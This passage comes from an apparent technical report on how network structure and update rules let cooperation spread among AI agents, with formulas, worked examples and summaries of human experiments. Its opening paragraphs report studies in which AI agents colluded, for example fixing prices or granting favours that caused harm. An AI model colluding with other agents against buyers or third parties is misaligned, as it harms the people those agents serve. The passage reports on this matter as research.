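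Part of the disagreement is about what "cooperation" means. Trivedi and colleagues use it for the process by which a society settles on good arrangements, which can include competition. By this definition, price-fixing is a failure of cooperation, though the skills sellers need for it are the same under any definition. Trivedi and colleagues answer the objection that groups of agents can collude by arguing that a single, well-behaved AI system is no real alternative, because it too will have to deal with people, institutions and other algorithms. They would rely on regulation, reputation systems and carefully designed market rules.

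Others, including the researcher Eric Drexler, have argued that developers can readily prevent collusion by restricting agents' communication, training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few studies have tested whether this works. The evidence since then is mixed. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the shared channel, favours fell from 86% of tasks to 20%, but a third of the remaining favours on the risky tasks caused harm. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the restriction on messages contributed to the agents' collusion. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the shape of the network can promote or deter collusion.

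A more selective approach would be to develop only the abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that the ability to make contracts may be one, since everyone bound by a contract has to agree to it. But two sellers could agree to a contract that fixes prices without the consent of the buyers who would pay them. An operator that offers agents enforceable contracts therefore still has to decide which pairs may use them, and for what.

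## Calculating whether a network favours cooperation

For the agents that check each other's work, b/c is 3, so checking can spread only if the network's threshold ratio, (b/c)*, is below 3. The method in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* gives this threshold for any connected network of three or more agents. It uses only the links and their weights, which represent how often two agents interact and copy each other.

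### The model

Each agent plays the donation game with all its neighbours and receives the average payoff, f. Its influence on others is 1 + δf, where δ is the strength of selection. At each step, one agent chosen at random copies a neighbour's strategy. The chance of copying a particular neighbour is proportional to that neighbour's influence multiplied by the weight of the link between them. Biologists call this death-birth updating, because in their models an animal dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place. The block of cooperators on the ring tended to grow under this rule.

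Under weak selection, δ is close to zero. If δ is 0.01 and an agent's two neighbours earn 2 and 0, the neighbours' influences are 1.02 and 1, so the agent copies the higher earner 50.5% of the time.

No agent invents a new strategy, so eventually everyone cooperates or everyone defects. The fixation probability of cooperation is the chance that one cooperator, placed at random among defectors, converts the whole population. If payoffs had no effect, this chance would be 1/N in a population of N agents. A network favours cooperation if payoffs raise the chance above 1/N.

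### Meeting times

Under weak selection, copying is almost random, so we can first work out which agents tend to share a strategy when payoffs have no effect, and then which of them earn more.

An agent got its strategy from a neighbour, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Tracing a strategy backwards therefore gives a random walk through the network. If the walks from two agents meet, both agents got their strategy from the same source.

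The meeting time M(i, j), also called the coalescence time, is the average number of steps before walks from agents i and j meet. At each step, one of the two walkers, chosen at random, moves to a neighbour. M is zero if i and j are the same agent, and otherwise:

M(i, j) = 1 + ½ × (average of M(k, j) over i's neighbours k) + ½ × (average of M(i, k) over j's neighbours k)

The 1 counts the current step, and the other two terms cover the two walkers' possible moves. If the links have weights, the averages are weighted by them. Each pair of agents has one equation, and a computer can solve all the equations together.

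M(i, j) also equals the average number of steps during which i and j have different strategies before one strategy takes over. A short meeting time therefore means that the two agents usually behave alike.

The threshold depends on three averages of these times. Each average, tₙ, is the average meeting time between the agents at the two ends of a random walk of n steps. The walk starts at an agent chosen with probability proportional to its degree (or its total link weight).

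Under death-birth updating, an agent competes with agents two links away, because when their shared neighbour drops its strategy, either may supply the new one. The table compares a cooperator with such a competitor. T is the average time until all agents have the same strategy.

| | Time spent paying c | Time spent receiving b from a typical neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | T | T − t₁ |
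| **Competitor two links away** | T − t₂ | T − t₃ |

The cooperator pays the cost for longer than its competitor does, by t₂. But it also has a cooperating neighbour for longer, by t₃ − t₁. Cooperation has the advantage when b(t₃ − t₁) is greater than ct₂, so if t₃ is larger than t₁, the threshold is:

(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

### A chain of four agents

Suppose four agents, numbered 1 to 4, form a chain with links of equal weight. By symmetry, their six pairs have only four different meeting times.

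When the walkers start at agents 1 and 2, half the time the walker at 1 moves, and it can only go to 2, where the walks meet. Otherwise the walker at 2 moves, and it is equally likely to go to 1, where the walks meet, or to 3, which leaves the walkers two links apart. The walkers therefore have a one in four chance of ending up two links apart, which gives the first equation in the table. The other equations follow in the same way.

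| Pair | Equation | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|
| An end and its neighbour (1–2 or 3–4) | u = 1 + w/4 | 15/7 |
| The middle pair (2–3) | v = 1 + w/2 | 23/7 |
| Two links apart (1–3 or 2–4) | w = 1 + u/4 + v/2 + x/4 | 32/7 |
| The two ends (1–4) | x = 1 + w | 39/7 |

Substituting the other three equations into the third gives w = 2 + 9w/16, so w = 32/7, and the other values follow from it.

The next step is to average these times over random walks. The end agents have one link each and the middle agents have two, so a walk starts at an end with probability 1/3 and in the middle with probability 2/3. After three steps, a walk from agent 1, for example, is at agent 2 with probability 3/4 and at agent 4 with probability 1/4. The average meeting time over three-step walks from agent 1 is therefore 3/4 × 15/7 + 1/4 × 39/7 = 3.

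| Length of walk | Starting at an end | Starting in the middle | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 15/7 | 19/7 | t₁ = 53/21 |
| Two steps | 16/7 | 8/7 | t₂ = 32/21 |
| Three steps | 3 | 20/7 | t₃ = 61/21 |

The threshold is 32/21 divided by 8/21, which is 4. With b = 3 and c = 1, this chain does not favour checking, but it would if each check saved the partner more than 4 units.

The effect is small either way. With δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over the chain with a probability of about 24.95% if b = 3 and 25.05% if b = 5, compared with 25% if payoffs had no effect. "Favours" therefore means only that payoffs make cooperation more likely, not that most agents will cooperate.

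### Networks where every agent has the same degree

If every agent has k neighbours and the population is much larger than k, the threshold is close to k. Ohtsuki and colleagues found this rule in 2006 and explained it by comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete to be copied by the same neighbour. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, which is worth b. But it loses c by helping each of its k neighbours, so it does better than the defector only if b is greater than kc.

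In a smaller population, the exact threshold is higher:

(b/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2)

| Degree k | Threshold with 100 agents | Threshold with 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.18 |
| 20 | 32.67 | 20.79 |
| 40 | 196 | 43.39 |
| 50 or more | None | 55.44 at k = 50 |

With 100 agents, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation once each agent has 50 neighbours, because each cooperator then helps at least half the population, including many of its competitors. With 1,000 agents, the limit is 500 neighbours. An operator that wants a small group to cooperate therefore has to keep the number of neighbours per agent especially low.

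A ring can also be too small to favour cooperation. For the checking agents, with b/c = 3, it must have at least nine members. The ring of six in the background section has a threshold of 4, so b/c = 3 is too low.

The complete network of six has a threshold of −5. A negative threshold means that the network never favours cooperation but can favour spite, where an agent gives up some of its own payoff to harm a neighbour. This network favours spite if each unit of payoff given up does more than 5 units of damage. Spite can help an agent in such a small group because the neighbour it harms is also a competitor.

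When links have unequal weights, neighbours must be counted differently. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, studied networks in which all agents spend the same total time interacting but may divide it unevenly among their neighbours. An agent's effective number of neighbours is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of time it spends with each one. An agent that spends half its time with one partner and a quarter with each of two others has 2.67 effective neighbours instead of 3. The formula above still works if k is a suitable average of these numbers, with more weight on agents whose random walks take longer to meet again.

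### Why a star never favours cooperation

In a star, a random walk alternates between the hub and the outer agents, so a walk of one or three steps always has the hub at one end and an outer agent at the other. By symmetry, all such pairs have the same meeting time. So t₃ equals t₁, and the benefit b cancels, leaving only the cost c. With five outer agents, t₁ and t₃ are both 7/3 and t₂ is 4/3, so cooperation has a disadvantage of 4/3 times c however large b is.

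The outer agents compete to be copied by the hub, which is also the only neighbour that can help them. If the hub cooperates, it helps them all equally. A cooperating outer agent therefore gives up some payoff that its defecting competitors keep, and receives no more help than they do.

The same is true of a two-sided market in which every buyer has a link of equal weight to every seller. All the sellers have the same buyers as neighbours, so a seller that cooperates gains no advantage over its competitors. A two-sided market with some links missing can be different, as in the chain of four with agents 1 and 3 as buyers and 2 and 4 as sellers.

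These results concern strategies that spread by copying, so they don't imply that a team led by an orchestrator will fail to cooperate if its owner instructs every agent to cooperate.

### Irregular networks

Most networks of agents have no such symmetry, so the paper that introduced the formula also reports thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of up to 150 agents. The networks were generated with ten methods, including some that produce a few highly connected hubs. Of these networks, 71% had a positive threshold, so they favour cooperation if the benefit is large enough.

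Cooperation generally became harder as the average degree rose, and every positive threshold in the survey was higher than the network's average degree. But networks with the same average degree often had very different thresholds. Another shortcut, the average degree of a randomly chosen agent's neighbours, gave reasonable estimates of the threshold for many networks, but its estimates for others were far off.

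Even a full list of the agents' degrees doesn't determine the threshold. Among the 112 possible connected networks of six agents with equal link weights, some have the same list of degrees but different thresholds. Only 43 of the 112 have a positive threshold. An operator can use the average degree for a first guess, but should calculate the threshold before relying on that guess.

The calculation is practical for networks of a few thousand agents. In 2015 or 2016, an approximate method took 12 seconds on a 2011 laptop for a network of 1,000 agents with an average degree of 4, and 2 minutes for 2,000 agents. A network of 5,253 people from a long-running health study in Framingham, Massachusetts, took about 3.5 hours on a computing cluster. The Framingham network's threshold was 7.96, above its average degree of 6.5.

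According to Wang and colleagues, the largest population for which anyone has reported a threshold calculated this way is about 5,000. They note that a laptop can easily simulate a grid of 160,000 agents, so simulating the copying process directly makes more sense for a large platform.

### When payoffs matter more

The formula is exact only when payoffs barely affect copying. To test it when payoffs matter more, the researchers simulated four kinds of random network with 100 agents each, running each network 500,000 times. They set δ at 0.025 and the cost at 1, so cooperating reduced an agent's influence by 2.5% of its baseline. The formula still predicted the threshold accurately.

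The calculation may fail for agents that respond strongly to payoffs, such as agents that always copy their most successful neighbour. Wang and colleagues show this on a grid of 10,000 agents. Under weak selection, one strategy soon took over. When they made selection ten times stronger, cooperators and defectors kept coexisting in changing proportions. In that case, an operator would want to know the usual share of cooperators, which the fixation probability does not give.

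A general formula for strong selection is unlikely to exist. *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics* (Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2016) proves that it is NP-hard to tell whether a newcomer has any chance of taking over in a model where agents with higher payoffs spread their strategies more often and agents with negative payoffs never do. No efficient method can therefore solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An operator can still simulate its own network, but may have to repeat the simulation for each design it considers.

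The formula assumes a single cooperator in a random position, but an operator might launch several cooperative agents at once. Richter (2019), in *Evolution of Cooperation for Multiple Mutant Configurations on All Regular Graphs*, examined every network of 6 to 14 agents in which all agents have the same number of neighbours (the degree), from three up to all but two of the other agents. With several initial cooperators, the result depended on where they started and on details of the network beyond its degree. The networks that helped cooperation most, especially at low degrees, contained clusters joined to the rest by only one or two agents. Cooperators could establish themselves in such a cluster before spreading. In very large populations, only the degree mattered.

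### When agents change strategy differently

The update rule can change whether a network favours cooperation. The table gives thresholds for large networks in which every agent has k neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues supplied the result for the third rule, and Allen and colleagues compared the other four.

| How a strategy spreads | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A random agent copies a neighbour, more often a successful one (death-birth) | k |
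| A random agent passes its strategy to a neighbour, more often an unsuccessful one | k |
| A random agent keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, depending on how well each is doing (imitation) | k + 2 |
| A successful agent is more likely to pass its strategy to a random neighbour (birth-death) | None |
| An unsuccessful agent is more likely to change, and copies a random neighbour | None |

Under the last two rules, agents compete with their immediate neighbours, the same agents they help. Under the first two, they compete with agents two links away, so some of the benefit they provide doesn't go to their competitors.

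The last two rules describe ordinary behaviour. An owner might leave an agent alone while it does well, then copy the settings of any neighbouring agent after a bad month. If most owners did this, lowering the degree would not help cooperation spread. For the checking agents, a long ring has a threshold of 2 under death-birth updating and 4 under imitation, so with b/c = 3 it favours checking only under death-birth updating.

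On irregular networks, the birth-death threshold varies from one network to another. For the chain of four it is about −2.5, so the chain never favours cooperation under that rule. In 2019, Allen and colleagues called it an open question whether any irregular network does.

Agents may also copy others that they never work with. The method can handle this with one network for interactions and another for copying. If every agent is equally likely to copy any other, for example from a public list of everyone's strategies and earnings, the threshold is −(N − 1) for any interaction network. An operator that limits who works with whom could therefore undo the benefit by publishing such a list.

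The threshold also depends on how agents judge success. In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) added λ times the neighbours' average payoff to each agent's own payoff, then used the total to determine which strategies spread. A positive λ might represent a platform that rewards agents partly for their partners' results, while a negative λ might represent agents that care about doing better than their neighbours. Moderate positive values lowered the threshold and slightly negative ones raised it.

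In a large network where every agent has k neighbours and no two neighbours of an agent are linked, the threshold is (k + λ)/(1 + λ) for λ above −1. With four neighbours, the threshold is 4 when λ is 0, 3 when λ is 0.5 and 7 when λ is −0.5. Even one agent that makes such comparisons can shift the threshold. Xiong and colleagues found that, in networks with hubs, the agent's effect grew roughly in proportion to its number of links.

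Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, advise choosing the update rule that fits the situation. An operator that doesn't know how its agents change strategy can calculate the threshold under several plausible rules. If b/c is above the threshold under some rules but not others, the operator has to test how the agents change strategy before choosing the network.

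## Changing a network so that cooperation spreads

When b/c is below a network's threshold, the operator can try to lower the threshold by adding links, removing them or changing how much agents use them. For the agents that check each other's work, b/c is 3, so a change has to bring the threshold below 3. Most known results again assume weak selection, death-birth updating and payoffs averaged over an agent's neighbours.

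### Strengthening one tie per agent

An operator can keep every link and simply give each agent a regular partner. Suppose each agent has one tie of weight w, which it shares with its partner, and k other ties of weight 1. In a population much larger than k, the threshold is:

(b/c)* = (w + k)² / (w² + k)

The table shows the result for k = 3.

| Weight of the strong tie | Share of time with the partner | Threshold |
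|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4 |
| 4 | 57% | 2.58 |
| 10 | 77% | 1.64 |

For the checking agents, w has to be above 3, which means that each agent spends more than half its time with its partner.

The threshold falls because cooperators are helped in return more often. A cooperator does well if the agent it helps is also the one most likely to copy it, because the copy then helps it back. If agent A chooses a neighbour in proportion to the weights of its ties, and that neighbour chooses one of its own neighbours in the same way, the neighbour chooses A 25% of the time with four equal ties and 61% of the time with w = 10. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* gives the threshold on networks like these as 1 divided by that probability.

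The formula applies only if agents also copy their partners this often.

Pairing agents is less effective when every agent is also linked to every other. With 100 agents, no benefit is large enough for cooperation to spread unless the strong tie has a weight above 12. The required benefit drops below 3 only at a weight of about 140, when an agent spends 59% of its time with its partner.

Pairing also creates the steady contact that makes collusion easier, so it suits only the relationships that the operator has decided to foster.

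### Dividing agents into islands

Instead of pairs, the operator can form small groups, or islands, with full contact inside each one and little contact between them. If N agents live on n islands of equal size and contact between islands is very rare, the threshold approaches:

(b/c)* = (N − 2)(N − n) / (Nn − 2N + 2n)

| Islands | Agents on each | Threshold with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 2,401 |
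| 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.26 |
| 25 | 4 | 3.13 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |

A lone cooperator must first take over its own island, a small complete network where cooperators do badly. If it succeeds, everyone there earns b − c, while agents on a defecting island earn 0, so cooperation has the advantage when a strategy spreads from one island to the other. Smaller islands are easier to take over. Islands of four are slightly too big for the checking agents, but 99 agents on 33 islands of three would have a threshold of 2.04.

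The islands should also be the same size. With two islands and 100 agents in total, no benefit is large enough for cooperation to spread if the sizes differ by ten or more. Equal sizes also gave the lowest threshold for three and four islands, and the paper conjectures that this holds for any number.

Contact outside the pair keeps the threshold low only if it is rare in total. Suppose the 100 agents form 50 pairs, and each agent's tie to every outsider is a hundredth as strong as the tie to its partner. The 98 outsiders together take up about half of the agent's time, and the threshold is 4.1 instead of 1. Making those ties ten times weaker lowers it to 1.2, but strategies and anything else the agents could usefully learn from outsiders then take longer to spread between pairs.

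### Joining stars

A single star never favours cooperation, but joining two stars at their hubs can. Suppose each star has five outer agents, everyone in the first star cooperates and everyone in the second defects, with b = 3 and c = 1. The cooperating hub earns 1.5 on average, since five of its six neighbours help it. The defecting hub can copy either this hub or its own outer agents, which earn 0. The cooperating hub can copy either its own outer agents, which earn 2, or the defecting hub, which earns only 0.5. Cooperation therefore spreads across the link more easily than defection does.

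The table gives the thresholds for stars with many outer agents.

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Join the hubs of two stars | 2.5 |
| Join an outer agent of one star to an outer agent of the other | 2.8 |
| Join the hub of one star to an outer agent of the other | 3 |
| Join the hubs of ten stars, each to every other | 1.61 |
| Link the outer agents of one star in pairs | 8 |
| Link the outer agents of one star in a ring | 7.7 |

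A figure caption in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* gives 3 for joining two outer agents, but the derivation in the paper's appendix gives 2.8. A general formula in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) also gives 2.8.

As the number of stars grows, the threshold approaches 3/2 if every hub is linked to every other. This is below the network's average degree, which is close to 2, whereas every positive threshold in the survey of 1.3 million random networks was above the average degree. Fotouhi and colleagues found that linking the hubs in a ring gives the same threshold when the stars are large, so an operator joining ten stars needs only 10 links between hubs instead of 45.

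Smaller stars have higher thresholds. Two joined stars with one outer agent each form the chain of four, whose threshold is 4. The checking agents need at least four outer agents per star, which gives a threshold of 2.93. Making the stars unequal also raises the threshold, from 2.5 to about 4.5 if both are large and one is ten times the size of the other.

For teams with orchestrators, this would mean letting the orchestrators work with and learn from one another while the workers stay in their own teams. This arrangement matters only if the agents choose their strategies by copying other agents.

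### Linking groups that do not cooperate

Fotouhi and colleagues asked whether sparse links could also make other kinds of uncooperative group favour cooperation. They started with groups that form complete networks, which never favour cooperation on their own. The table shows results for groups of 50, calculated using their approximations for large groups. A broker is an extra agent that links two groups.

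| Connection | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|
| Two groups with one direct link | 2,500 |
| Two groups with one broker between them | 1,000 |
| Two groups with two brokers in a row | 200 |
| Two groups with five brokers in a row | 50 |
| Ten groups in a ring | 62.5 |

Every arrangement makes cooperation possible in principle, and brokers help a great deal, but none of these thresholds is close to 3. If agents are in large, tightly connected groups, the operator would do better to split the groups than to add links between them.

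Two-sided markets respond better to linking if one side is small. Suppose two separate markets each have three buyers and many sellers, and every buyer deals with every seller in its own market. Linking a buyer in one market to a buyer in the other gives a threshold of about 10.5. If the sellers are the small side, the link has to join two sellers, whom the operator may want to keep apart.

The same pattern appeared in less regular networks. In one example, Fotouhi and colleagues took four random networks, three that never favoured cooperation and one with a threshold of about 43. When they linked each pair of agents from different networks with a probability of 1%, the combined network had a threshold of about 14. They also looked at four real friendship networks, two among schoolchildren, one in a high school and one in a karate club. In each, the whole network was better for cooperation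 than any of its communities would have been alone.

Linking groups is less useful when each already favours cooperation. The combined network still favoured cooperation in every such case tested, but sometimes only at a higher benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) than either group required alone.

### Networks built to spread cooperation

All these thresholds describe agents that barely respond to payoffs. Svoboda and Chatterjee (2024), in *Density amplifiers of cooperation for spatial games*, designed networks for agents that respond strongly. In their game, two cooperators earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns nothing. An agent's payoff is the total from all its neighbours instead of the average.

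The network is a long line of alternating big and small hubs. When T is 2, a big hub has 40 neighbours, including 36 outer agents with no other links, and a small hub has six neighbours. A few extra agents connect each big hub to the small hubs beside it.

Suppose one random pair of neighbours is compared at each step, and the one with the lower payoff always copies the other. A big hub that starts as a cooperator with a couple of cooperating neighbours can convert its outer agents one by one. Once it has 12 cooperating neighbours, it earns at least 12. None of its neighbours can earn more than 12, because each has at most six neighbours and earns at most 2 from each, so the hub keeps cooperating. It then converts the small hubs next to it, which convert the next big hubs, and cooperation spreads along the line.

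Svoboda and Chatterjee proved that the chance of cooperators taking over the whole network approaches 1 as the network grows, even if they are rare at the start. The proof covers three update rules: the one above, a version in which all agents update at once, and, on a slightly different network, a version in which the less successful agent sometimes wins. In simulations with 10,000 agents and T = 2, cooperation almost always won under the first rule when 4% of agents started as cooperators. When the less successful agent could sometimes win, 2% was enough. Cooperation never won on a grid or a complete network, and it won on a star only if the hub started as a cooperator.

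The design depends on total payoffs. If a platform ranked its agents by average earnings per job, it would remove the advantage of having 40 neighbours, which is what makes cooperation spread. Cooperation could also take over slowly. When T is 2, the proof's upper limit on the number of steps is about 2.6 million times the square of the number of agents. The actual number may be far smaller, but the simulations under the first rule don't show whether it is, because they stopped as soon as one hub became unbeatable.

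In the donation game, the known designs needed b/c above 1.5 under weak selection, and nobody knew whether any network could work below 2 under stronger selection. In *Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games*, Svoboda and Chatterjee (2025) constructed a network that promotes cooperation for every selection strength and every b/c above 1. Each network also works for a range of values around those it was built for, which is useful because an operator will rarely know b/c exactly. Chowdhury (2026) states in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* that the result applies to death-birth updating with total payoffs.

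### Cooperation when successful agents spread their own strategies

In 2019, Allen and colleagues left open the question of whether any irregular network can favour cooperation under birth-death updating. Chowdhury proved that weighted networks can. Any network with at least six agents and a path that visits all of them can be weighted to bring the threshold as close to 1 as the designer likes.

The simplest case is a chain of six agents whose five links have weights Q, q, 1, q and Q, where q is large and Q is much larger. Agent 3 passes its strategy mostly to agent 2, because their link is much stronger than the one between agents 3 and 4. Agent 2 almost always passes its strategy to agent 1 and rarely back to agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 therefore end up with agent 3's strategy, while agent 3 hardly ever changes. In the same way, agents 5 and 6 end up with agent 4's strategy.

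The chain soon behaves like two teams of three. If one team cooperates and the other defects, each cooperator earns about b − c and each defector about 0, so whichever of agents 3 and 4 cooperates is more likely than the other to pass its strategy across the middle link. The cooperating team has this advantage whenever b is greater than c.

On a larger network, the designer picks a path through all the agents, sets suitable weights along it and makes every other link very weak. Unequal weights seem essential. Chowdhury cites a numerical check of equally weighted networks with three to eight agents, which found none that favoured cooperation under this rule.

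If Q is q³, the threshold is about 1 + 6/q. With q = 100 the threshold is about 1.06, but the outer links are then a million times as strong as the middle one. A successful takeover needs about 3q copying attempts on average, or 300 here, most of them between agents that already share a strategy. At one attempt a day, converting six agents would take about ten months.

The first cooperator can build a team if it is agent 3 or 4, but it almost always disappears in the other four positions, so a cooperator placed at random fails at least two-thirds of the time. With five agents in a chain, no weights can bring the threshold below 7, even when the first cooperator is equally likely to appear anywhere. If new strategies instead arise as copying errors, they tend to appear in agents that change strategy often, and the chain of five then never favours cooperation.

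### Choosing whom each agent helps

In the standard model, a cooperator helps all its neighbours and gives up some payoff for each one, so a hub with 50 neighbours gives up 50 times as much as an agent with one. *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each cooperator helps only some of its neighbours, chosen in advance. Agents can still copy any neighbour. Selection is weak, and each agent's payoff is the sum over its interactions.

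Even choosing recipients at random helped. On networks with hubs, the threshold tended to be lowest when each agent helped one neighbour and highest when it helped all of them. The researchers then wrote an algorithm to find the best recipient for each agent. It starts by dividing each agent's help equally among its neighbours, then shifts the shares step by step to lower the threshold until each agent has one recipient. They checked it on 3,000 networks of ten agents, which are small enough to try every possible choice.

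In the best arrangements, agents with few neighbours mostly helped well-connected agents (hubs), and hubs mostly helped their least connected neighbours. A hub that receives a lot of help earns a lot, so others copy it when it cooperates. But if hubs also help each other, a cooperating hub can support a defecting one, then copy it and lead its own neighbours to defect too. Having hubs help agents with few neighbours avoids this.

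Meng and colleagues turned the pattern into a rule that an operator can use without the algorithm. Agents with fewer than N/(4ξ) neighbours help their best-connected neighbour, and those above this cutoff help their least-connected one. Here N is the number of agents, and ξ is the average squared degree divided by the square of the average degree. With 100 agents, an average degree of 4 and an average squared degree of 40, ξ is 2.5 and the cutoff is 10 neighbours. The rule's thresholds were only slightly higher than the algorithm's.

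However, a low threshold can come with less help. In a network of 20 agents with an average degree of 6, full cooperation means 120 acts of help per round in the standard model, but only 20 if each agent helps one recipient. Some agents may get no help. If the checking agents followed this rule in a star with ten outer agents, all ten would check the hub's work, while the hub would check only one of theirs. An operator that needs every piece of work checked would have to add that requirement and accept a higher threshold.

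### Speed, starting points and different games

Networks that make takeover likely often make it slow. Tkadlec (2020), in *A role of graphs in evolutionary processes*, studied this trade-off for strategies with a fixed advantage and proposed networks that balance likelihood and speed in different ways. Speed may matter more to an operator than the threshold. If the platform replaces its agents with new models every few months, cooperation that needs a year to spread won't have time to take over.

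An operator can sometimes avoid a bad starting point by choosing where to introduce cooperative agents. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) found that careful placement helps most in very small networks. It makes almost no difference to the threshold in large networks where every agent has the same degree. Placement can matter in networks with hubs or very unequal weights, as in Chowdhury's chain.

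The effect of a network can also reverse when the update rule changes, even without a game. *Structural Properties of Games on Graphs* (Svoboda, 2025) compared four networks of 11 agents in which one strategy was always slightly better than the other. Under birth-death updating, only the star raised the better strategy's chance of taking over above its chance on a complete network. Under death-birth updating, only the "fan" did, which is a star whose outer agents are also linked in pairs. Svoboda then combined two parts, one suited to each rule, into a network of 1,001 agents that worked under both. Nobody has shown that this approach works for cooperation, but an operator unsure how its agents copy could sensibly try it.

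Changing the game can matter just as much. In a public goods game, each member of a group can pay a cost c into a shared pot, which is multiplied by r and split equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. In *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024), each agent hosts one such game for itself and its neighbours. A star network does favour cooperation here, provided r is above 4.

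Each outer agent plays in its own group, which contains only itself and the hub, and in the hub's group, which contains everyone. A cooperating outer agent contributes 2c in total and gets back rc/2 from its own group. Its contribution to the hub's group benefits all the outer agents equally, which gives it no advantage over them. It therefore does better than a defecting outer agent only if rc/2 > 2c, that is, if r > 4.

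When r is above 4, an outer agent on the star gets back more than it contributes whatever the others do. Cooperating is then not a sacrifice, so the star's result is less impressive than it may seem. Joining the hubs of two stars gives a stronger result. With total payoffs, death-birth updating and many outer agents, cooperation is favoured whenever r is above 1, even though an outer agent can still get back less than it contributes.

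Whether cooperation spreads more easily on the fan than on the star in this game depends on how agents copy each other. Under death-birth updating, cooperation requires r above 3.375 on the fan and above 4 on the star. If each agent instead compares itself with one random neighbour before deciding whether to copy it, the threshold for the fan is 5.25. An operator whose agents share a pool of computing time could therefore make cooperation either easier or harder by adding links between outer agents, without changing b/c, r or the number of agents.

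## Choosing between fixed partners and partner switching

The thresholds calculated so far assume that agents copy successful neighbours and that the links between agents never change. People who play the same games for money behave less mechanically, so experiments with them are a useful check on the theory. These experiments also test an operator's choice between giving each agent lasting partners, letting agents drop and replace their partners, and deciding on the changes itself.

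### When fixed links help people cooperate

Early experiments found little benefit from fixed links. Traulsen and colleagues (2010) put people on a square grid where each had four neighbours and b/c was 3, and found no more cooperation with fixed neighbours than with changing ones. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analyses what appear to be the same games, with 400 players in 25 groups. Fifteen groups kept the same grid throughout, and the other ten got new neighbours after every interaction.

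*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) used a larger grid of 169 players with eight neighbours each. Cooperation fell to a low level and stayed there. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) compared five fixed networks of 24 people, ranging from separate cliques to a random network. The network's shape had no significant effect on how much players contributed to the shared pot.

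Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) tested whether hubs, players with many more neighbours than others, increase cooperation. About 1,200 high-school students played on either a grid or a network with hubs. Cooperation was similar on both.

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that the conditions in most of these games were too harsh for cooperation to last. The degree rule requires b/c to exceed the number of neighbours, and few of the earlier experiments met that condition. The researchers therefore put 109 Yale students on rings of about eight people, with two neighbours each and b/c at 6. In every round, each student helped either both neighbours or neither, then saw what each neighbour had done and earned. Some groups kept the same neighbours for 50 rounds, while the others were reshuffled before each round. Cooperation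 held steady on the fixed rings and declined on the reshuffled ones.

A second experiment ran online with 1,163 people in groups of about 24. Each game lasted 15 rounds, though the players did not know this in advance. The researchers tested every combination of two, four or six neighbours with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game when b/c was greater than the number of neighbours, and kept falling otherwise. It also fell when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours, even if b/c was greater than their number, so having few partners was not enough unless they stayed the same.

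Some of the earlier games had payoffs that don't reduce to a simple benefit and cost, so Rand and colleagues used a more general ratio to compare them. If a player earns R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector, the ratio is:

(R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

For the donation game, this is 2b/2c, or b/c.

| Experiment | Neighbours per player | b/c or equivalent | Did fixed links help? |
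|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 8 | 5.67 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | No effect of network shape |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 4, or 3.13 on average | 5.67 | No |
| Rand and colleagues, students | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2 or 4 | Above the number of neighbours | Yes |

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' result is the exception in the table, but they ran each network only once, so chance could have had a large effect. One possible source of chance is where the cooperators start. In Brask and Brask's simulations of networks with hubs (*Connected cooperators and Trojan horses*, 2019), more cooperation survived when the cooperators started in well-connected positions.

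Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) also failed to find stable cooperation with a b/c of 5 and four neighbours, but they hadn't told their players the payoffs. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players experimented to work them out, which breaks up clusters of cooperators. In Rand and colleagues' own online games, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c was above the number of neighbours, and 14.1% of the time otherwise. If players experiment 5.1% of the time, the theory requires a b/c of 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. The checking agents' b/c of 3 would then be too low even on a long ring.

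The results are mostly consistent, although people may not be copying successful neighbours as the theory assumes. When b/c is above the number of neighbours, help from a single cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating, so a player who only wants to avoid losing points can keep cooperating. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulated players who learn from experience and found the same pattern. With two neighbours each, fixed links helped these players when b/c was 6 but not when it was 2.

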